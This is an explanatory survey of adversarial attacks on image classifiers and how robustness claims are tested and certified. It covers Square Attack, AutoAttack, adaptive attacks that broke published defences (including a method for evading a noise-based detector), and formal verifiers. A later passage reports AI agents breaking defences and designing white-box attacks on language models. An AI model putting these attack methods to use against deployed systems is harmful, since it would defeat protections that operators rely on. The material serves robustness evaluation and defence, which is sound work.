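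Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) adapted this idea to image networks in *Square Attack*. Each trial changes a square patch of pixels at a random position. The attack uses the full perturbation budget at every trial and shrinks the squares on a fixed schedule (*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, 2022). On ImageNet, it needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier L-infinity attack of this type. Gradient masking does not affect it because it does not use gradients.

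When a system returns only a label, the attacker can start from any input that gets a different label and search for the boundary along the line between that input and the original. For the three-input classifier, suppose the attacker knows that (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) gets a "no". The midpoint between this input and the original is (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), which also gets a "no". Halving the distance to the original again gives (0.35, 0.5, 0.25), which gets a "no" and is within the 0.05 budget, so the attack succeeds after two queries.

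When an image has thousands of pixels, most lines from it meet the decision boundary too far away, so a label-only attack must try many directions. Croce and colleagues describe RayS, by Chen and Gu, as a state-of-the-art attack of this kind, but the robust accuracies measured with it tended to be higher than those the models' designers had published.

The attacker can also search on a substitute model instead of the target. One way is to train the substitute on the target's outputs for many inputs, then attack it using gradients. Some of the resulting adversarial examples will also fool the target. Carlini and Wagner made their examples more likely to transfer by continuing the search until the wrong class's score led by a chosen margin, rather than stopping as soon as the input was misclassified.

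How well an attack on a substitute network transfers to the target depends on the substitute. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% held-out accuracy, and seven steps of PGD on the network itself reduced this to 50.0%. Images produced by the same attack on a separately trained copy, also adversarially trained, reduced it to 64.2%. Images produced using an ordinarily trained copy reduced it only to 86.0%.

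| Attack | What it uses | Typical search for one image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign method | Gradients | 1 step |
| PGD | Gradients | 7 to 100 steps from each of 1 to 20 starts |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | Gradients | 20 runs of 10,000 steps |
| FAB, aimed at 9 classes | Gradients | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Class scores | Up to 5,000 queries |
| Label-only search | Labels | About 10 queries to locate the boundary in each direction |
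| Transfer | A substitute's gradients | PGD on the substitute, then 1 query to the target |

### AutoAttack

By 2020, researchers had many attacks to choose from, and each attack had settings to choose as well. A poor choice made a defence look stronger, so robust accuracies from different papers were hard to compare. Croce and Hein therefore combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack, the test that RobustBench uses:

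1. APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
2. APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, also for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries.

RobustBench runs the four attacks in this order and gives each one only the images that survived the previous attacks. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

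Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the one exception, their figure was 0.03 points higher, but the original evaluation had used 200 steps of PGD from 180 starting points.

The table shows the accuracy that each part left on four of these models, including a CIFAR-10 model by Xiao and colleagues.

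| Model | Held-out | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
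| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

On Xiao and colleagues' model, FAB found no perturbation that worked, and Square Attack did better than either version of APGD. Together, the four attacks lowered accuracy more than any one did alone, because they succeeded on different images. APGD with the DLR loss was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best of the four on any model. Each of the other three was at least 59 points behind the best on at least one model.

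Mądry and colleagues' conjecture held up fairly well on their own models. Years later, AutoAttack lowered the published figures by only 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points on MNIST. Nearly all the MNIST drop came from Square Attack, which does not use gradients.

AutoAttack's fixed settings made results comparable because researchers could run the same test on every model without tuning it. But designers can adapt a defence to a test that never changes. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack, and adaptive attacks designed for a particular defence can still do better.

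AutoAttack remains the usual starting point. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* to test an image classifier whose internal state starts at random values. Because the gradient varies between runs, they used a version that averages it over 20 runs. They also ran PGD with 10 to 100 steps from five starting points, Square Attack on its own, and a transfer attack from a standard network.

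### Comparing attacks at equal cost

Papers that introduce a new attack often compare it with older ones on different models or with unequal amounts of computation. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) built *AttackBench* to make these comparisons fair. They tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, allowing each implementation a total of at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. AttackBench also keeps the smallest successful perturbation from each run, whereas many attack programs return only the last one.

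To score an attack, AttackBench plots the model's accuracy under that attack as the budget grows. A stronger attack pushes the curve down sooner and leaves a smaller area $A$ beneath it. The benchmark compares this with $A^*$, the area left by taking the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found for each image. If $\rho$ is the model's held-out accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero, the score is

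$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

An attack scores 0% if it finds no successful perturbation up to $\varepsilon_0$ and 100% if it matches the combined result on every image. Suppose $\rho = 0.9$, $\varepsilon_0 = 1$, $A^* = 0.30$ and $A = 0.36$. The score is then 0.54/0.60, or 90%.

For L-infinity budgets on CIFAR-10, the targeted and untargeted versions of APGD led with average scores of 97.6% and 97.5%, while the sign method scored 62.9%. No attack reached 100% for any norm, which supports combining several attacks. Nearly all the top attacks rescale the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the step length, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size.

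The same attack could also score very differently in different implementations. The original version of APGD for L1 budgets scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the widely used ART library scored about 26%. ART's version started from five random points by default instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet with L-infinity budgets, the original APGD scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97.0%. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, and the other used the DLR loss.

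A tester who picked the weaker program would overestimate a model's robustness and see no sign of the error. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues summarize the project in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) and urge testers to check an implementation carefully before relying on it.

### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

AutoAttack has a fixed design, but the number of passes it makes varies because an image goes on to the next attack only if it resists the current one. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) reports that under L-infinity budgets, AutoAttack used an average of about 190 passes per image on models with no robustness and nearly 6,700 on the most robust ones. These averages imply close to 10,000 passes for an image that survives all four attacks.

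Scionis and colleagues built alternatives limited to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. They started with a pool of minimum-norm attacks, including a new version of APGD that adjusts its budget as it runs. An algorithm then divided the passes among the attacks step by step, each time choosing the addition that most improved the AttackBench score per extra pass. Some attacks received only 100 or 200 passes because running them longer rarely helped. They chose the combinations using 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others.

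| Norm | Test models where the 12,000-pass ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack, over all budgets | The same, at AutoAttack's usual budget | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack, at the usual budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack, so the ensemble was stronger for L1 and L2. AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the usual L-infinity budget, which the main RobustBench leaderboards use. The comparison over all budgets is less exact because AutoAttack tests one budget at a time and the researchers had to estimate its curve from ten points.

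With the ensembles, a tester can also reject a weak model early. More passes can only lower a model's estimated robustness, so the tester can stop if a new model already does worse after 4,000 passes than an older one did after 12,000.

The scores are relative to the pool, so a score near 100% means an ensemble found perturbations nearly as small as the smallest that any attack in the pool could find. Smaller ones may exist. The pool also contains only attacks that use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that it cannot reliably test models whose gradients are hidden. For those models, AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients.

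## What does it show when an attack finds nothing?

Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 400 of those 950. The attack may have missed adversarial examples for the other 550, so the model's robust accuracy on the 1,000 images is at most 55% and could be as low as 0%. A better attack might lower the upper bound, but raising the lower bound above 0% requires a proof that some of the 550 images have no adversarial examples.

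How much we learn from a failed attack depends on how often the attack succeeds when an adversarial example exists. Say we think an image is equally likely to be robust or vulnerable. If an attack that succeeds on 95% of vulnerable images fails on this one, the probability that the image is robust rises from 50% to about 95%. If the attack succeeds on only 4% of vulnerable images, the probability rises to just 51%. This success rate varies from model to model, and an attack that works well on most networks can have a rate near zero on a new defence.

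### When the gradient gives no direction

The three-input classifier in the previous section computes the score $2x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3 - 1$. It outputs "yes" for the input (0.4, 0.5, 0.3), where the score is 0.2. Suppose its designer rounds every input value to the nearest tenth before computing the score. The score then changes in jumps and is constant between them. The gradient at this input is zero, so PGD started there never moves and finds no adversarial example at any budget.

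PGD gives that result with budgets of 0.04 and 0.06, but it is correct only at 0.04, where every allowed input rounds back to the original. At 0.06, the attacker can submit (0.34, 0.56, 0.24), which rounds to (0.3, 0.6, 0.2) and has a score of −0.4. The attacker can find such an input by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient and applying it when checking the score.

Thermometer encoding, a defence by Buckman and colleagues, masks gradients in much the same way. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. Under an attack the designers built for these encoded values, their CIFAR-10 network kept 50% accuracy at a budget of about 8/255. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reduced accuracy to 0% with an attack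 that used the real encoding to compute the network's outputs but a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients.

Buckman and colleagues had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and measured 80% robust accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 30%, while Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for adversarial training without the encoding. The combined network did worse because it had trained only against the weak attack. The original paper's results already included a warning sign, since adversarial examples made on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while the designers' attack, with full access to the defended network, lowered it only to 80%.

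Randomness can hide the gradient too. Xie and colleagues resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so the gradient for one random choice was a poor guide to the next. They dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of the choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%. In a third group of defences, the input passes through so many repeated computations that the gradient shrinks towards zero or becomes extremely large.

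Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the threat model each paper had chosen. The claims held up for the other two defences, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a variant of it.

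### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is one designed for the defence being tested. Almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). To find out whether these evaluations were good enough, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, aiming for variety. They got past all thirteen, and the designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

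One of the thirteen was k-winners-take-all, by Xiao and colleagues. It keeps only the $k$ largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values survive and make the output jump. The designers intended this to make gradients useless. They tested the defence mainly with gradient attacks and with adversarial examples transferred from another network, and reported 50.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model.

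Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps instead of the original maximum of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the model's output for changes to a test image within 0.1% of the pixel range, and saw short plateaus separated by jumps. The gradient described only the current plateau, so at each step they used 20,000 random perturbations to estimate the average slope over a wider area, and followed that instead. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0.16%, far lower than after AutoAttack was run on a model with the same defence.

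The second case is a detector, which rejects suspicious inputs instead of trying to classify them correctly. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth and colleagues assumed that adversarial examples are more sensitive to random noise than ordinary images are. Their detector adds noise to an image and rejects it if the predicted class loses too much of its lead over the other classes. They reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

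Tramèr and colleagues worked out why standard attacks were so easy to detect. PGD keeps raising the loss after the model's answer has changed, so the wrong class gets an abnormally large lead, which noise can reduce. Carlini and Wagner's minimum-norm attack stops just across the decision boundary, where a little noise often changes the answer. An adversarial example that resembled an ordinary image in both respects should evade detection.

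The attackers took an ordinary image of a different class, recorded its logits, and used PGD to give the attacked image the same logits. The detector caught only 17% of the resulting images. When the attackers also averaged over the random noise during the search, the detector caught none, although it still rejected some ordinary images. The detector's designers had also tried averaging over noise, but they used PGD with its usual goal of a high loss, which still produced overconfident images.

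Exposing other failures required no such insight. Pang and colleagues had tested an ensemble of networks with several similar attacks of ten steps each, and reported 48% robust accuracy at a small perturbation budget. Tripling the step size lowered this to 26%, using 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. A different attack then fooled the ensemble on the remaining images.

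An attack could get past a defence without reducing its accuracy to zero. One of the thirteen defences kept 43.9% accuracy, about the same as the adversarially trained model it was built on. The original figure of 57% was too high, but the model still had the robustness it got from adversarial training.

Tramèr and colleagues warn against reusing their attacks as a fixed test. They argue that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. An attack that was adaptive for one defence becomes a standard attack when researchers apply it to another.

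### A defence that one line of code undid

A search can also fail because of a programming mistake. Sabre, a defence that Diallo and Patras presented at a leading security conference in 2024, filters each image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reported that the best attacks succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the previous best defence.

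Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced the result to one line of the evaluation code. The line made the attack treat Sabre's filter as if it returned its input unchanged, which discarded the filter's usable gradient. That approximation is sensible when a filter has no usable gradient, as in the rounding example above. With the line corrected, robust accuracy fell to 0%.

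The paper's results should have raised suspicion. Sabre appeared to be 92.66% accurate at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same gray square. Diallo and Patras replied that accuracy should collapse at that budget in theory, but that an attack is not guaranteed to find the perturbations that would cause this. That is true, but it means the 92.66% resulted from a weak attack and is not evidence that the model was robust.

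The designers then released three revised versions of the code. Each time, Carlini reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 4% or less by changing only one line. On the last version, PGD raised accuracy to 100%, so he reversed the direction of its steps. He sent the resulting adversarial examples to the designers, but they did not verify them.

### Signs of a failed search

Some results should make a reader doubt the attack whatever the defence is. Athalye and colleagues list five:

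- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack. On a speech-recognition task, Sabre's accuracy was 91.21% after one step and 95.68% after 20.
- An attack without gradients does better than one with them. An attacker who has gradients can always ignore them, so the gradient attack must be missing something.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
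- A larger budget brings no more successes, even though it allows every perturbation that the smaller one did.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images, even though adversarial examples must then exist.

Carlini and colleagues included most of these signs in their 2019 checklist for evaluations. They also advise doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack finds more, trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image, and running any new attack on a deliberately broken model. The checklist has no pass mark. Carlini listed seven of its recommendations that the Sabre paper had not followed, and Sabre's designers gave a reason for each omission. They said, for example, that gradient-free attacks were outside their threat model.

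The 2019 checklist comes with a warning that its items are neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defence could satisfy them all, and Mądry and colleagues' evaluation has held up well without doing so. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences mask their gradients without producing any of the five signs. Researchers had started to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence did not mask its gradients.

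Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automated this kind of check. Their program examines how the attack ran on each image and looks for six faults:

| Fault | How the program detects it |
| --- | --- |
| No gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error |
| Unstable loss | Random moves of at most 0.001 change the loss by 10% or more on average |
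| Discarded success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that is not one |
| Too few steps | At least 1% of the attack's total progress came in the last ten steps |
| Poor substitute | The altered image fools the substitute model but not the real one |
| Stuck search | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget |

The third fault is a programming error, which Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

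They applied the program to the original evaluations of seven defences, most of them already known to be wrong, and it found at least one fault in each. It found none in two evaluations that they considered sound, one of an ordinary network and one of an adversarially trained network. Repairing the faults reduced the robust accuracy of defensive distillation, whose extreme outputs leave the attack without a usable gradient, from 95% to 1%. The repaired attacks left 9% on k-winners-take-all and at most 3% on each of the others. The program still reported faults for k-winners-take-all, which suggested that a better attack could reduce its accuracy further, as Tramèr and colleagues' attack had.

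Pintor and colleagues also ran two versions of APGD on six further models with published claims of robustness. With an unlimited budget, the attacks got stuck on at least two of ten images for every model. The researchers call these evaluations unreliable, which is a reason to try other attacks but does not show that the published figures are wrong. An attack can get stuck far from the original image without having missed an adversarial example within 8/255 of it. They also warn that a run with no detected faults does not rule out a stronger attack.

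Records of an attack's progress can mislead in other ways. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) compares two small networks that classify pictures of clothing, one adversarially trained with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. Their average losses rose along similar curves during PGD, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. Yet at a budget of 0.2, one network had 8.35% robust accuracy and the other 68.24%.

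The contrast is less striking than it looks, because Durgule recorded the curves at a budget of 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracies were also similar, at 73% and 75%. The curves therefore reflected robustness fairly well at that budget but gave no indication of it at 0.2. His measurements of gradient direction are more informative. In the network trained with the smaller budget, the gradient pointed in nearly the same direction from one early step to the next, with an average cosine similarity of 0.76. The average was 0.20 in the other network, which was at least as robust at both budgets. A steady gradient therefore makes the search look orderly but does not indicate a more robust model.

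### Planting an adversarial example

All of these checks look for symptoms. A more direct approach is to give the attack a problem with a known solution and see whether it finds it. Zimmermann and colleagues designed such a test, which they call the binarization test. For each test image, it works as follows:

1. Take many random perturbations that lie well inside the perturbation set, and one or more that lie on its edge.
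2. Keep the whole defended network except its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two possible answers. It must answer "inner" for the original image and the inner perturbations, and "edge" for the perturbations on the edge.
4. If the new layer gets all of these right, each edge point is an adversarial example for the original image, because it is within the budget and gets a different answer.
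5. Run the original attack on the modified network and record whether it finds any input with the answer "edge".

The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also run a random search with about the same number of tries. If random search does nearly as well, the planted examples are too easy to find, and passing the test is little evidence that the attack is strong.

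Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether the original evaluations of thirteen published defences could find planted adversarial examples, and eleven failed. Nobody had yet broken two of those eleven defences. For one of the two, by Sarkar and colleagues, the attack scored 0.04, missing the planted example on 96% of images. A coding mistake had let some of the network's internal settings change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

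The other unbroken defence was a detector by Yang and colleagues with a published robust accuracy of 99%. The original attack targeted the classifier but not the detector. An attack that targeted both scored 0.99 on the test and reduced robust accuracy to below 12%.

The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the model's predicted class instead of its true class. On images the model already misclassified, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test cannot detect this flaw, because the modified network always classifies the original image correctly. In the other evaluation, random search found the planted example more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

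A high score is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because it shows only that the attack can find a planted error in a network with the same internal layers, and the real errors may be harder to find. The test can also be too hard, since requiring the new last layer to classify more inner points correctly leaves less room for adversarial examples, so even an attack that would break the real defence may fail it. For four of the thirteen defences, the improved attacks that broke them still scored below 0.95, which suggests that even better attacks exist.

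### Who designs the adaptive attack?

In most of these cases, a few specialists read the paper, studied the code and built an attack by hand. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could replace this work. If so, a defence may be untested only because no specialist has had time to attack it.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, measured how well AI agents can break defences. An agent receives a paper describing a defence, together with its code, and has to produce images that fool the defended model. The benchmark can score the result automatically by running the model on those images. In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report that they found 211 suitable papers with public code. After a few hours' work on each, they could run the defences from only 46, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions.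 These 46 papers gave them 51 real implementations, to which they added 24 cleaner ones from a self-study course.

In the 2025 conference version, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the exercises, breaking 75% and 79%. Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the real defences and Opus 4 broke 30%, so most of the progress between them did not show up in the exercise results.

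These scores are out of date. The project's public table of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the paper predates every model released in 2026. Current agents are much stronger and would probably break considerably more than 37%. They can also invent general methods. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents designed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing attacks.

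The failure of early 2025 agents to break a defence was poor evidence that it was robust. Researchers had already published successful attacks on some of the defences in the benchmark, and giving the agents the paper describing such an attack did not significantly improve their success rate.

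## Can robustness be proved instead of searched for?

For a linear classifier, robustness can be proved with one line of arithmetic. The three-input classifier from the section on attacks has a score of 0.2 at (0.4, 0.5, 0.3). Changing each value by up to $\varepsilon$ lowers the score by at most $6\varepsilon$, so no allowed change can flip the answer if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.2/6, or about 0.033. This calculation is called a certificate, and it covers all of the infinitely many inputs within that limit, including any that a future attack might try.

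A verifier is a program that looks for certificates. For an image classifier, it tries to prove that the correct class's logit stays above every other logit throughout the perturbation set. The correct class's smallest lead over each wrong class is usually too hard to compute exactly, so the verifier computes a lower bound on it. If the bound is positive for every wrong class, the image is certified. If any bound is negative, the image may still be robust, because the actual smallest lead may be positive.

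### Interval bounds

The cheapest method carries a range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. If the inputs $x$ of a linear layer $Wx + b$ lie between $l$ and $u$, its outputs lie between

$$W^{+}l + W^{-}u + b \quad\text{and}\quad W^{+}u + W^{-}l + b,$$

where $W^{+}$ contains only the positive weights and $W^{-}$ only the negative ones. A ReLU then raises any negative end of a range to 0.

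Interval bounds are exact for a single linear unit but become loose when several units depend on the same inputs. Take

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),$$

with $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1. Both $a-b$ and $b-a$ range from −1 to 1, so each ReLU can reach 1, and the interval bound is $y \le 2$. But the two units can't both be on, because $a-b$ and $b-a$ have opposite signs. In fact $y = |a-b|$, which never exceeds 1.

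These errors grow quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the tighter bounds inside digit classifiers with interval bounds. The final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 units, and by up to 792 in one with six such layers.

### Branch and bound

Suppose we need to prove that $y \le 1.5$ in the example above. The interval bound of 2 is not good enough, but we can split the problem on the sign of $a-b$:

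- If $a \ge b$, the second ReLU is off, so $y = a-b \le 1$.
- If $a < b$, the first ReLU is off, so $y = b-a \le 1$.

The two cases cover every input, so $y \le 1.5$ always holds.

Branch and bound repeats this step. The verifier computes bounds. If they don't settle the question, it picks a ReLU that could be either on or off and treats the two cases separately. It drops each case it can prove and keeps splitting the others, stopping if it finds an actual adversarial example. Once every ReLU in a case is fixed, the network is linear there and the verifier can settle the case exactly, so the method is complete. Because the problem is NP-complete, the verifier may need a case for every on/off pattern, but good bounds can rule out many patterns at once.

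A verifier needs to split only the ReLUs that an allowed perturbation can switch. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) point out that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of which can switch, is probably easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that can all switch.

### Linear relaxations

Intervals are loose because they forget how a unit's value depends on the input. A linear relaxation keeps track of this by trapping each ReLU between straight lines. If the ReLU's input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

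$$\lambda z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}(z-l)$$

for any slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the example, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so the upper line is $(z+1)/2$. Adding the upper lines of the two units gives

$$y \le \frac{a-b+1}{2} + \frac{b-a+1}{2} = 1.$$

The terms in $a$ and $b$ cancel, which gives the exact maximum without any splitting.

It doesn't always work so well. Replace the second unit's input with $a+b-1$, so that

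$$w = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1).$$

The true maximum is again 1 and the interval bound is again 2, but the relaxation now gives $w \le a + 0.5 \le 1.5$. To prove $w \le 1.2$, a verifier has to combine relaxation with splitting:

1. If $a < b$, the first unit is off and the upper line for the second gives $w \le (a+b)/2 \le 1$. This case is done.
2. If $a \ge b$, the first unit equals $a-b$ and the bound is $1.5a - 0.5b$, which can still reach 1.5. The verifier has to split again.
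3. If $a+b \ge 1$ as well, both units are on and $w = 2a-1 \le 1$. Otherwise, only the first is on and $w = a-b \le 1$.

Three cases are enough here, instead of one for each of the four on/off patterns. In a network with hundreds of units that can switch, reducing the number of cases can make an otherwise infeasible proof feasible.

Better relaxations alone won't remove the need for splitting. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that many published verifiers are versions of one method, which relaxes each nonlinear operation separately. They used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds any such method could give. The smallest perturbations that PGD found were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest perturbations these bounds could certify. The bounds also fell well short of exact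 answers from a complete verifier, so weak attacks can't explain the whole gap.

### What current verifiers can settle

Verifier developers compare their tools each year at VNN-COMP, a contest with common hardware and time limits. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues). α,β-CROWN combines linear relaxations with branch and bound, adjusts the slopes $\lambda$ by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds, and handles thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

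It won again in July 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In the main track, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

The contest also shows how much harder proving robustness is than attacking. A deliberately simple entry ran PGD and then tried linear relaxations without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs.

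Small networks have become much easier to verify. Three tools settled all 186 problems about the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied in 2017, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The original verifier took days on some of these problems and never finished others.

Image classifiers are harder to verify. One benchmark had 200 problems based on two residual networks for CIFAR-100, with 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, and a limit of 100 seconds per problem. The winner settled 80% of them, proving robustness in 127 and finding counterexamples in 33. These problems are harder than average because the benchmark excluded images that basic linear bounds could certify.

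The main image networks were no larger in 2026 than in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues' (2025) *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The largest in both years was VGG16, an older ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its problems let the attacker change only one pixel. The vision transformers had two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255. By comparison, Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with up to 316 million parameters.

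Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a network's weights across two GPUs, which reduced peak memory by over a third without changing the bounds. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights.

A certificate also depends on the verifier being correct. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no equally simple check for a proof. The organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from fourth-placed NeuralSAT, one from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck. They catch a false proof when another tool finds a counterexample, and some problems contain planted counterexamples that PGD struggles to find. In the long term, they want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

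### Training networks to be verifiable

How a network was trained can matter more than its size for proving its robustness. Xiao and colleagues ran a verifier for up to an hour per image on a small, adversarially trained digit classifier, and it proved robustness for only 19% of the images. They then trained the network with a penalty on large weights and removed the smallest weights. With a limit of two minutes per image, the verifier proved robustness for 89% of the images, while held-out accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 98.99%.

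Certified training makes the bounds part of the training loss. It uses an upper limit, often computed with intervals, that may exceed the true worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training uses the highest loss an attack can find, which may fall below it. Because the bounds are loose early on, training often starts with a tiny perturbation budget. One network in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) reached its full budget of 8/255 only halfway through training.

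Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and a verifier certifies. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks produced by a recent certified-training method, which α,β-CROWN checked on 10,000 test images each. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with L-infinity budgets:

| Budget and network | Held-out accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
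| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255, seven layers | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255, seven wider layers | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255, seven layers | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255, seven wider layers | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

The undecided images could be robust or vulnerable, so at 2/255 the narrower network's true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%, and the wider network's is between 60.3% and 74.6%. The wider network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy. Attacks can lower the upper bound of such a range, which is why *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports accuracy under AutoAttack alongside certified accuracy.

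Closing these gaps by running the verifier for longer takes a lot of compute. The undecided images alone took almost 35 days of verifier time across these four networks and two others for another dataset.

At 8/255, the narrower network's robust accuracy is between 35.5% and 36.8%, so a perfect verifier could raise the certified figure by at most 1.3 points. The best attack-tested model on the same benchmark and budget, by Bartoldson and colleagues, has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% held-out accuracy.

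Lipschitz-based networks, a different design, hold the certified record at this budget, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). These networks limit how fast their outputs can change as the input changes. If no perturbation of size $r$ can change the difference between two logits by more than $Kr$, then a lead of $m$ over every other class certifies the prediction against all perturbations smaller than $m/K$. Their certified accuracy had reached a little over 40% by 2024, far below 73.71%.

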